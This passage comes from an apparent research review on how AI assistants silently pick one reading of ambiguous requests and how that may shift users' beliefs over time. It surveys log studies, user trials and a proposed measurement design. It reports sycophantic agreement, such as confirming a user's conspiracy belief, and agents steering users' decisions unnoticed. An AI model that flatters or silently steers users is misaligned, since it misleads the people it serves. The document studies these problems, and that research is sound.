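An assistant can also show users where other readings would have led. Ye and colleagues built an interface for this called the "conceptual multiverse". For each open-ended question, a model prepares a tree of decisions in advance. Someone who asks whether we should fear death might first choose whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. Each choice leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. The user can go back and choose differently, or start from an answer and trace the decisions behind it.

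The trees for philosophical questions averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers, and those for poems averaged 464 decisions and 632 complete poems. One program checks the trees for problems such as missing options or options that commit the user to more than their wording indicates, and another repairs them. An expert in each field helped the researchers adjust the checks, which eventually matched the expert's verdict on 91% of new test cases. However, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote and checked the trees, so it may omit a reading and then fail to detect the omission.

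Fifteen students tried the interface, five in each of three fields. The philosophy students developed a position with ChatGPT, wrote a short essay, explored the tree for up to 20 minutes and then revised their essays. One first argued that identical things can differ from indistinguishable ones, then reversed that answer. Two changed a definition or conclusion, one reorganized the essay around different readings of the question, and one added open questions at the end.

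In the second field, five participants described how an AI assistant should respond to a difficult request. They ranked four sample replies, then explored a tree. Two changed or added to their ideal reply, and the other three kept their reply but refined the reasons for it or the help it offered. Three participants became more confident and two became less confident. One said that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident." This could be a healthy reaction if the participant had been sure of an answer only because they had not seen alternatives.

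Four of the five poetry participants said they had learned something about writing from the tree, while none said so about ChatGPT. But some participants found the number of options overwhelming. One philosophy student worried about losing sight of the original question, and a poetry student felt the system was pushing ideas on them.

These results show that people can use such an interface and that it can raise possibilities they had not considered. But everyone used the tree second, and nobody spent the extra time with ChatGPT or alone, so more time to think might have worked as well. The researchers also relied on participants' accounts of what had changed and did not measure whether the revised work was better or whether people caught more mistakes.

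The complaints about structure raise a further concern, which is that users who choose freely at every step are still choosing among questions and options that a model wrote. A tree of alternatives could influence which distinctions users consider important, even if they can still reach any of the answers, just as autocomplete influenced which subjects people wrote about.

### Comparing effort, errors and reliance

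| Remedy | Effort for the user | Errors caught | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Users must reply, but spend less time on the answer | Good questions recover many missing details; people may catch fewer remaining flaws | People accept more answers, both correct and flawed |
| Stated assumptions | Users must read them, and may need to correct them | No clear gain from editing alone; fewer wrong beliefs about code when combined with questions and tests | People still declare flawed work finished |
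| Visible alternatives | About 20 to 35 minutes of exploration in the study | Unknown | Confidence rises for some people and falls for others |

In *Is That Clear?*, people who replied to the assistant's questions spent about 46 fewer seconds reviewing and evaluating each of the assistant's answers, but this excludes the time they spent replying. If two replies take less than 46 seconds, the questions save time overall. Part of that saving may come from people skipping checks they should have made.

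The table also compares very different tasks. A missing detail in a picture, a late delivery and an overlooked rule in a program are not equally easy to notice, and none of these experiments gave people the same ambiguous request with each remedy in turn. The evidence on both benefits and drawbacks is strongest for questions, mainly because researchers have studied them in larger experiments.

Still, the results suggest ways to combine the remedies. After asking a question, an assistant could keep the user's reply visible beside the answer, as Aporia does. This might make users less likely to think that their reply settled everything related to the question. The assistant could also end with a short list of assumptions that came up during the work, ordered by how much they could change the result.

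For a small ambiguity, the assistant can give both figures, but this soon becomes impractical. If it also has to cover two definitions of the year and two treatments of returns, the manager will receive eight figures and may read only the first.

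## Records of real use and studies over time

In most experiments on silent assumptions and their remedies, people work on a task that researchers chose, usually in a single session. Ordinary users bring their own questions, stop when they like and often return the next day. Researchers can use records of these users' conversations to see whether assistants misread people outside the laboratory, and studies lasting several days to see whether people change as they keep using an assistant.

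### Failures that users do not mention

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit requests from the English conversations, then drew a random sample of 100,000.

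Three language models first tagged each conversation in the sample with signals, such as a user correcting the assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 then labeled whether the assistant had failed, using only a short report of the tags and not the conversation itself. A failure was visible if the user reacted to it, for example by complaining or repeating the request, invisible if the user did not, and mixed if the user caught some problems and missed others.

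Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

The 79% figure is a poor estimate of how often users fail to notice a problem. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to react. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%, and even that must include people who noticed the problem and left. For example, a manager who realizes that the assistant reported units instead of revenue might look up revenue in a spreadsheet without replying, and the log would contain no sign that the manager had noticed.

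Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight types. Some could easily result from a silent assumption and others could not.

| Type | What happens | Could a silent assumption cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent mismatch | The assistant gives a plausible answer to something the user did not want, and nobody points it out | Yes, if it chose the wrong reading |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's goal | Yes, through carry-over |
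| Death spiral | The assistant repeats much the same output despite corrections | Yes, if it keeps returning to its first reading |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant contradicts itself without acknowledging it | Yes, if its reading changes between answers |
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution or a complaint | Possibly, but the reason is unknown |
| Partial recovery | The assistant or user spots a problem but only partly fixes it | Possibly |
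| Confidence trap | The assistant confidently gives false information and the user accepts it | Rarely, since the answer is false |
| Mystery failure | None of the other types fits | Unknown |

The silent mismatch was one of the three most common types. Each of the three appeared in more conversations than the 7,632 visible failures, so the silent mismatch affected more than 7.6% of the sample. It was especially associated with creative writing, where a short request leaves much unspecified.

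Silent mismatches differ somewhat from silent assumptions, because they include plain misreadings of clear requests and leave out silent assumptions that turned out to be right. The labeling model also had to infer what the user wanted from what they typed. If a manager asks "How did our sales do last year?", reads the answer and leaves, no labeler can tell whether the manager meant revenue. The count probably misses many cases where both readings fit the words equally well.

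"Drift" in this scheme means a change within one conversation, so it doesn't measure interpretive drift over months. It was also hard to label. When Opus and GPT-5.4 separately labeled 10,000 conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on drift and 0.73 on the silent mismatch, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even the higher figure needs some caution. When the two models worked from the reports of tags, they agreed in 94% of cases on whether and how a conversation had failed, compared with 86% when they read the conversations. Potts and Sudhof chose the reports for this reason. But two labelers who read the same report will tend to agree even when it is wrong, so the greater agreement may not mean greater accuracy.

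Potts and Sudhof had four recent models answer 2,000 single-message requests from WildChat. The "silent assumption" tag from the first step applied to 15.8% of the original replies and 10.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A related tag, for answering without clarifying the request, fell from 39.5% to 21.7%. Similarly, in *HumanAgencyBench*, newer models asked better questions than older ones.

The level is much less certain, and the 10% figure is a rough guess at how often a recent model makes silent assumptions in everyday requests. Two labeling models agreed about the "silent assumption" tag on 81% of conversations, but given how often each used it, they would have agreed on about 76% by chance. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.20.

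The overall failure rate for these requests fell from 41.7% to under 10% with the newer models, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. The second result is weak evidence about users, because no user saw the new replies or could react to them.

A study by Anthropic examined how people behave when Claude's output looks finished. According to The Decoder, 12.3% of the conversations in the study produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more precise instructions at the start, but afterward they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. People may check less when output looks polished. But users who gave better instructions may also have had less missing context to point out, and users can test a program by running it,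 which wouldn't appear in the chat.

### When users hand over a judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious kinds of influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. A small model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three risks. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

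Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development.

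The three risks differ in how much they have to do with interpretation:

- **Distorted beliefs** mostly have little to do with it. The most common cause was sycophantic agreement, as when Claude confirmed that a user was the target of an organized conspiracy. A different reading of the request would not have made that answer right.
- **Distorted value judgments** are a mixed case. Someone who asks whether their partner is "toxic" has not said what standard to apply, and the assistant applies one by answering. But many of these users openly wanted a verdict, so they knew whose judgment they were getting.
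- **Distorted actions** come closest to silent assumptions. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person who wants to protect a forest and, short of time, has an AI draft a public comment that fails to reflect their position. The assistant had to decide what to argue and how firmly, and the person may send the comment without noticing.

The researchers found some real cases of the third kind, in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

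Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that might make users easier to influence: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability. These describe the user's situation rather than how the assistant read a request, but they may affect *q*, the chance that a user notices a wrong reading. Someone who tells an AI "you know better than me" is unlikely to check what it assumed.

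The study measured grave influence on personal matters, but silent assumptions usually have a small influence on ordinary ones. Its results therefore don't show that silent assumptions affect fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The manager's question about sales, for example, would probably score "none" on all three risks, if it passed the first filter at all.

In a separate set of conversations, those on which users had submitted feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model, and they note that different people may have started giving feedback or that users may have come to trust AI more. The data also compare different conversations at different times, so even a real rise would not show that each conversation had changed individual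 users further.

The researchers argue that small instances can compound. A person who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect it, and then make the next decision based on those circumstances. This is plausible, and a budget built on unit sales could shape the next year's targets in a similar way. But the study analyzed one transcript at a time, so it could not test the argument.

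Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval is therefore weak evidence that an assistant understood what someone wanted, at least in personal matters. Training models on such ratings may also reward them for deciding for the user.

### How often coding agents stop to ask

Records of programming agents contain more direct evidence about questions, because the software logs each time the agent stops. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions in Claude Code. A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it next stops.

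| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To collect test output or details of a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
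| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In about half of these stops, Claude asked the user to choose between approaches or between readings of an unclear request. Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In contrast, models almost never asked about the trivia questions in Su and Cardie's study. A wrong guess in a long programming task wastes more work than one on a trivia question, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

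The shares cover only the occasions when Claude stopped, so they don't measure how many ambiguities it passed over. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as planning mode may also account for some of the questions.

New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In the whole sample, a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections. If the same share applies to experienced users, they interrupted for this reason in about 3% of turns. That is a minimum for how often they corrected Claude, since people can also wait for it to finish and object in their next message.

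Experienced users also let Claude act without asking permission more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This change may matter less for silent assumptions than it appears to, because a request for permission to edit a file shows the user what the agent is about to do but rarely shows which reading of the instructions led there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the product has since changed so that less approval is the norm on several plans, so the older figures may not describe current use.

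Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session with Claude in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. This could mean that Claude guessed better or that staff checked less. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favors the first explanation.

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), estimated who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

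Silent assumptions that matter are most likely to occur in the remaining 30% of planning decisions. For example, if a manager asks for a sales dashboard and Claude decides that it should show units sold, everything built afterward depends on that planning decision. The study does not separate the decisions Claude told users about from those that appeared only in the code.

Logs may also credit users with decisions that an assistant influenced, because the users agreed to them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an agent that leaned at random toward one of two defensible options. The analysts followed its lean on 86% of analytical decisions, but only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

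Knowing the subject seems to help users stay in control. In Anthropic's study, 15% of sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. This may be partly because people who know a subject leave fewer gaps in their requests. The comparison can't establish this, because the expertise ratings depended on how precisely users gave directions and how often they corrected Claude.

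### Five days with a personalized assistant

Logs rarely cover one person for long or record what that person believes. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial at Google DeepMind, did both to a limited extent. In the trial, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had an assigned topic, such as setting boundaries, and ended with a survey.

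The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions. The first kept no information between sessions. The second received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The third received a profile that a model wrote from a long questionnaire the person had filled in before the study.

This design can separate the effects of personalization, which differed between the groups, from changes that all the groups went through over the five days. The main results below are in points on the study's rating scales, except for the last three rows, which give the number of items.

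| Outcome | Change with each session | Difference with personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | None significant |
| How competent it seemed | +0.14 | None significant |
| How useful it seemed | +0.14 | None significant |
| Willingness to accept its advice | +0.08 | Lower after the first session, by 0.34 with memory and 0.39 with a profile |
| Personal details disclosed | +0.16 | Rose faster with memory, by a further 0.10 a session |
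| Impossible suggestions accepted | Measured once | None significant |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Measured once | 0.48 more with memory |

Most of the change came with repeated use. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over five sessions, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about the person. Personalization had no significant effect on closeness, regret about sharing information or how deep people felt their conversations had been.

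Personalization seemed to make people less willing to take advice at first. Remembered information could not have caused this in the group with memory, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the different instructions given to the personalized versions may explain the gap. For people with a profile, the gap narrowed from 0.39 points to about 0.2 by the fifth session.

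The last two rows come from a task after the final session, in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. People who used the version with memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than others did, but slightly more of the plausible ones. The result for plausible suggestions is more relevant to silent assumptions, because a default reading is nearly always plausible. But it was one of many exploratory comparisons that the researchers did not correct for chance findings, so it needs repeating.

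The growing willingness to accept advice could make people less likely to notice each later assumption, but the trial doesn't show this directly. It measured whether people said they would follow advice, not whether they followed it or checked it. It also had no group that answered the surveys without talking to a chatbot, so some of the change may come from getting used to the study or from the order of the topics. The published results exclude the people who dropped out before finishing all five sessions, about 10% of those who began, who may have liked the chatbot less than those who stayed.

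### How assumptions carry over between sessions

Laban and colleagues found that a model's early guess can persist within a conversation even after the user supplies the missing detail. Memory can carry a guess into later conversations. In the memory version of Akbulut and colleagues' trial, for example, a model summarized the conversations so far at the end of each day, and the researchers added the summary to the chatbot's hidden instructions for the next day.

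When an assistant carries summaries from one session to the next, a silent assumption can end up recorded as a fact about the user. Suppose a manager asks about sales, the assistant reports units and the manager moves on. A summary might then record that "the user tracks sales in units", though the manager never said so. In the next session, the same request no longer seems ambiguous to the assistant, because the summary in its instructions appears to settle the matter. The manager can't find the source of the mistake by scrolling up, since the original exchange is in another conversation.

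User profiles add another step of interpretation. In the trial, a model turned questionnaire scores into phrases. A score of four out of five, for example, could become "often stays on task". Someone who gave that answer may have been thinking of their job, but the chatbot might read the phrase during a conversation about their marriage.

Memory can also turn random variation into a consistent bias toward one interpretation. In Gao and Xiao's study of trading volume, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 split evenly between measuring volume in dollars and in shares. If a user asked about volume in ten separate conversations and the model chose independently each time, the chance of getting the same measure in all ten would be about 0.2%. If the assistant stored its first choice and followed it, the chance would be close to 100%, and the user might take the consistency as a sign that the measure was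 right.

The same mechanism is useful when the memory records something the user said, but risky when it records an inference. Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, models should keep such inferences separate from users' own statements.

The trial leaves this risk largely untested because Akbulut and colleagues told the chatbot to use what people had stated and not to speculate about them further. They call the effects of a chatbot's own inferences about its users an important gap for future research. Commercial assistants may also draw on such inferences, and on email or calendars, which contain many facts but not the purpose behind them.

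### Whether small effects add up

The clearest experimental evidence that a consistent bias can build up comes from a simpler task. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported a series of experiments with 1,401 people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). In one, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They chose "more sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more biased toward "more sad", and their bias grew as they continued. Seeing other people's answers did not amplify the bias as much.

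In this loop, as in interpretive drift, the default always leans in the same direction and the person gradually moves toward it. But participants made the same kind of judgment many times in quick succession, and they could see where the algorithm disagreed with them. A manager may ask about sales once a month, get other evidence in between, and never see a disagreement. The experiments show that influence can accumulate, but they can't be used to estimate how fast it would do so in a case like the manager's.

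Longer trials have mostly measured feelings and attitudes toward AI. Akbulut and colleagues describe a trial by Kirk and colleagues that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and whether it could draw on earlier chats. Access to earlier chats made people see the AI more as a friend than as a tool, but did not affect how much they liked the AI or their social and emotional health. A trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to sycophantic advice left people less satisfied with their contact with other people. These trials did not measure whether someone's understanding of "sales", "qualified" or "a healthy relationship" had moved toward the assistant's.

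Logs and trials have nearly opposite weaknesses. Logs cover huge numbers of ordinary requests, and users behave naturally because no one has set them a task. But logs contain only what people typed, so they can't show which interpretation users had in mind, whether they noticed the assistant adopting a different one, or what they believed a week later. In a trial, researchers can ask people these things and use random assignment to show what caused a change. But participants have to return day after day to topics the researchers chose, and so far researchers have varied the assistant's memory, warmth or flattery, not how it interprets requests.

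Limited access also restricts what researchers can learn from logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that outside researchers can rely on a company's published analyses, which often address the company's own questions, or on public collections, which lean toward casual use. WildChat is one such public collection, and people who accept public release of their chats in return for free access may rarely ask about their employer's revenue. In the company studies of Claude, privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they relied on a model's classifications.

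No published study appears to have tracked silent assumptions over time. Potts and Sudhof tagged them in single conversations but did not follow the users. Akbulut and colleagues followed users for five days but did not record what the chatbot assumed. Companies that store both conversations and memories could find an inference in a user's stored profile and count how many later answers relied on it. That would show how widely an assumption affects someone's work, but not whether the person would have chosen it.

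## Measuring interpretive drift across many interactions

To measure interpretive drift, researchers would need to know which readings an assistant adopts, what its users meant, and whether users' beliefs later move toward the assistant's defaults. Researchers have tried parts of this separately. The procedure below combines them, starting with inexpensive tests of the assistant alone and ending with a trial that follows people for months.

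| Step | What researchers do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect requests and list the forks in each | Tried for factual questions, code and data analysis |
| 2 | Run each request many times and record the reading chosen | Tried, mostly for data analysis |
| 3 | Score the spread of readings, the default, and the share of answer-changing forks left unflagged | Spread and default tried; the unflagged share is a proposal |
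| 4 | Ask users what they meant | Tried only for broad purposes, such as debugging |
| 5 | Track beliefs and decisions against a comparison group whose assistant flags its readings or picks them at random | Proposal; existing trials varied other features |

### Listing forks and recording readings

A list of forks drawn up in advance will leave some out. Bertran's team sorted agents' choices in the soccer analyses using a fixed list of 21 kinds of decision, and according to Balaji and colleagues, a third of the 1,120 choices did not fit it. Balaji's team instead used a system that works from the finished analyses. It extracts each decision from the code and merges decisions that differ only in wording. It then sorts the decisions into forks by checking whether one competent analyst could make both decisions in a pair within a single analysis.

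In the sales example, one figure can use the fiscal year and also exclude returns, so those choices belong to separate forks. It can't use both the fiscal year and the calendar year, so those are alternative readings at the same fork. When it is unclear whether two decisions are the same, the system keeps them separate, because wrongly merging them would record agreement that did not exist.

This works for data analysis because the code shows what an agent did. A chat reply may show only a number, but researchers can choose data in which each interpretation produces a different number. If units rose 3% and revenue fell 2%, an answer of 3% shows that the assistant measured units. Requests for advice rarely allow this, so someone has to judge from the text how the assistant interpreted the request.

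Rare interpretations take many runs to find. If an assistant adopts an interpretation 5% of the time, researchers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some runs should also include stored memories and earlier messages like those real users have.

*CLAIM* (2026), a method for deciding when to ask clarifying questions, puts each request to several models. It groups their answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of ambiguity. This can reveal readings that a single model never adopts. But models also disagree when some of them are wrong, so researchers would have to check whether answers differ because the models read the request differently or because one made a mistake.

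### Scoring a 90-to-60 split

In Gao and Xiao's study of trading volume, 90 agents measured dollars and 60 measured shares. Entropy expresses this spread in bits:

Entropy = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

With two readings, 0 bits means that every run agreed and 1 bit means an even split. A disagreement score, the chance that two users with the same question get different readings, is easier to interpret:

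Disagreement = 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48

Two users therefore have a 48% chance of opposite readings. But these figures combine two models with different habits.

| Agents | Dollars | Shares | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 bits | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (100 agents) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| Opus 4.6 (50 agents) | 80% | 20% | 0.72 bits | 32% |

The overall share of 60% depends on how many agents ran on each model. With 50 Sonnet agents and 100 Opus agents, it would have been about 70%. Researchers should therefore score each model separately, or weight the models by how many people use them.

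High entropy suggests that the assistant's answers are inconsistent. Low entropy can also be a sign of drift when the assistant doesn't state its interpretation, because a stable default always influences users in the same direction.

How often an assistant leaves its interpretation unstated should be measured separately. Suppose each of 100 replies to the manager's question resolves three ambiguities, two of which affect the answer. Together, the replies make 200 choices that affect the answer. If they state the chosen interpretation for 50 of those choices, the unflagged share is 75%. To find out which ambiguities affect the answer, researchers can rerun the request with each interpretation stated explicitly and compare the results.

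That check is still necessary when readings are split. Balaji and colleagues identified 17 forks that at least a quarter of the soccer analyses reached and that substantially divided the analysts. Together, these forks predicted about 26% of the variation in the analyses' verdicts but only 3% of the variation in the estimated effect size.

Judging whether an assistant stated its interpretation is also hard. When Potts and Sudhof had two models label the same conversations, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 on whether the assistant had asked a clarifying question but only 0.22 on whether it had stated its interpretation. The list of forks from step 1 could help, because "Did the assistant say whether it meant units or revenue?" is more specific than "Did the assistant state its interpretation?"

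### Asking users what they meant

The spread of readings shows how undecided a model is, but not what the user wanted. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in a similar score, the number of different programs a model writes for one request. That number doesn't show how an ideal version of the request would be worded.

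*On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (Wittig, Mailach and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recording users' intentions. Computer science students spent four months building a web application with a chatbot's help. Before each conversation, they chose a purpose, such as generating code or debugging. Two of the researchers later judged the purpose of each prompt in 135 conversations. About a quarter of the conversations began with a prompt that did not match the stated purpose, and only 39% matched throughout. Students usually first departed from the stated purpose in the second prompt, after reading an answer.

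These purposes are too broad to show which interpretation a student intended, since "debugging" doesn't specify which behavior counts as a bug. Some students may have picked any option to get past the menu. Researchers studying drift would need to ask about the specific ambiguity, as in "When you asked about sales, did you mean units, revenue or either, or had you not decided?"

Asking this question before the assistant replies may cause the manager to settle something they had left open, but if researchers wait until afterward, the reply may have changed what the manager remembers meaning. One solution is to randomly assign when people are asked. Suppose 70% of people say they meant revenue when asked before the reply, but only 50% do after reading an answer about units. The 20-point difference estimates how much the answer changed their account of what they meant.

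The replies would also provide values for the rate at which the default reading is wrong and for *q*, the chance that a user notices. The earlier loss calculation had to use invented values for both.

### Choosing a comparison group

People's beliefs change for many reasons over several months, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the assistant's effect. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, for example, participants in every group grew closer to the chatbot.

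Companies can already randomize how an assistant behaves in ordinary use. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 9,586 new users of the platform Agnes AI either a warm or a neutral persona for 18 days, with the same underlying model. The warm-persona group exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment with OpenAI that assigned people to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations and examined changes in their later preferences. Neither experiment varied how the assistant interpreted requests.

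A trial of interpretive drift could give one group the usual assistant, with stable and silent defaults, and compare it with any of three others:

- **Flagged readings.** The assistant names the reading it chose. This tests a remedy that companies could adopt, but users may also learn from the flags to write clearer requests.
- **Random readings.** The assistant silently picks among reasonable readings each time. This removes the consistent direction, though contradictory answers may alert users to the ambiguity.
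- **Opposite defaults.** One group's assistant always takes "sales" as units and the other's always takes it as revenue. This gives the clearest contrast, but the researchers have to choose forks at which both readings are harmless.

Researchers should measure the outcome when users don't have access to the assistant. Managers could rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agree that units sold are the best measure of a good year. Researchers could also record which figure the managers put first in their next annual report, since people may not act on the views they state.

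### How small movements accumulate

Suppose that each interaction moves the manager's rating by 0.02 points and that the manager retains 95% of any earlier movement. These numbers are invented. If *B* is the total movement so far, then:

next *B* = 0.95 × *B* + 0.02

The total stops growing at 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 points, when the 5% that fades equals the 0.02 that is added. Half of that movement takes about 14 interactions, and 90% takes about 45.

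If each interaction is equally likely to push the rating up or down, the average movement is zero. The variance, *v*, settles where *v* = 0.95² × *v* + 0.02², so the standard deviation is √(0.0004 / 0.0975), or 0.064 points. With pushes of the same size, the manager's rating typically ends up about 0.06 points from where it began, instead of 0.4.

The difference is greater across many users. Random readings nudge some managers toward units and others toward revenue, so the average stays the same, while a shared default moves it by 0.4 points. People who talk to one another may then reinforce this shift. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange opinions through an AI system with a fixed bias, and the effect of that bias grows as the exchange continues. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulates a group of artificial agents that started with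 an average belief of 0.5 in a statement and converged at 0.89 with very high confidence. Both papers use simplified models of people, so they show how a shared bias could spread but not how fast it would spread in a real company.

The result depends heavily on retention. With the same push of 0.02, movement levels off at 2 points for a manager who retains 99% of earlier movement and at 0.1 for one who retains 80%. In the model, movement fades with each interaction, but in practice it may fade with time or when the manager sees other evidence. A trial could test this by surveying people again several weeks after they stop using the assistant.

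### How many people a study needs

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the comparison group does not drift, the accumulation model gives the following numbers.

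| Interactions before the survey | Expected difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | About 39,000 |
| 5 | 0.09 | About 1,900 |
| 20 | 0.26 | About 240 |
| 60 | 0.38 | About 110 |
| No limit | 0.40 | About 100 |

A short study can therefore miss an effect that a longer one would find easily. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. With groups of that size and one interaction a day, a five-day trial would have about a 24% chance of detecting the drift in this example. A null result would be weak evidence about what happens after 60 interactions.

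The number of people needed also depends on the comparison group. If flagging only halves the drift, the difference levels off at 0.2 points and the trial needs about 390 people per group. If the groups have opposite defaults and each moves 0.4 points toward its own, the difference is 0.8 points and about 25 people per group are enough. Having everyone rate their belief at the start and adjusting for that rating cuts the required number by about half if the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.7.

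Testing people who work together complicates the design because one manager's "sales" figure can reach a manager in a different group. Wittig and colleagues assigned whole project teams to the same version of their chatbot, which reduces this problem, but each additional teammate then adds less information. With teams of six and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' ratings, a study that would otherwise need 100 people per group needs 150.

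Random drift is almost impossible to detect by comparing groups. The average does not move, and the standard deviation of people's ratings rises only from 1 to about 1.002. Detecting that increase would take nearly two million people per group.

### What published drift measures capture

Researchers use "drift" for several different things, and most of their measures follow the model rather than the user. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, define intent drift as the continued influence of instructions that the user has replaced or withdrawn. In their tests, a simulated user adds, changes and removes requirements before asking for a final answer. Their intent-drift gap is:

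Gap = success rate with the final request given directly − success rate after the changing conversation

Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59.2% of tasks when it received the final request directly and 18.4% after the conversations with the most changes, a gap of 40.8 points. Across all eight models, this gap ranged from 34 to 45 points. Conversation length explains little of it. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for control conversations with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.469 for the changing conversations.

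This is a good measure of carry-over after a correction. Zhang and colleagues also point out that deleting an old instruction may leave behind conclusions based on it. For example, an assistant could drop the note that "sales" means units but keep a ranking of regions by units. But the simulated user announces every change, so the gap can't reveal an assumption that nobody corrects.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measure drift within a conversation by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to possible next words. One is the model being tested, and the other is GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal. The measure, KL divergence, is zero when the probabilities match. The researchers then fit a line to the changes from turn to turn:

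change in drift = *a* + *b* × current drift

If *b* is negative, drift levels off at −*a* / *b*. The accumulation model has the same form, with *a* = 0.02 and *b* = −0.05, so its drift levels off at 0.4. For the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers inserted reminders of the goal.

The leveling off is encouraging, but noise can also make *b* negative, because a lower measurement tends to follow an unusually high one. The same would happen in repeated surveys of people. The choice of reference matters even more for silent assumptions. If GPT-4.1 and the tested model both interpret "sales" as units, the measure shows no drift, regardless of what the user meant.

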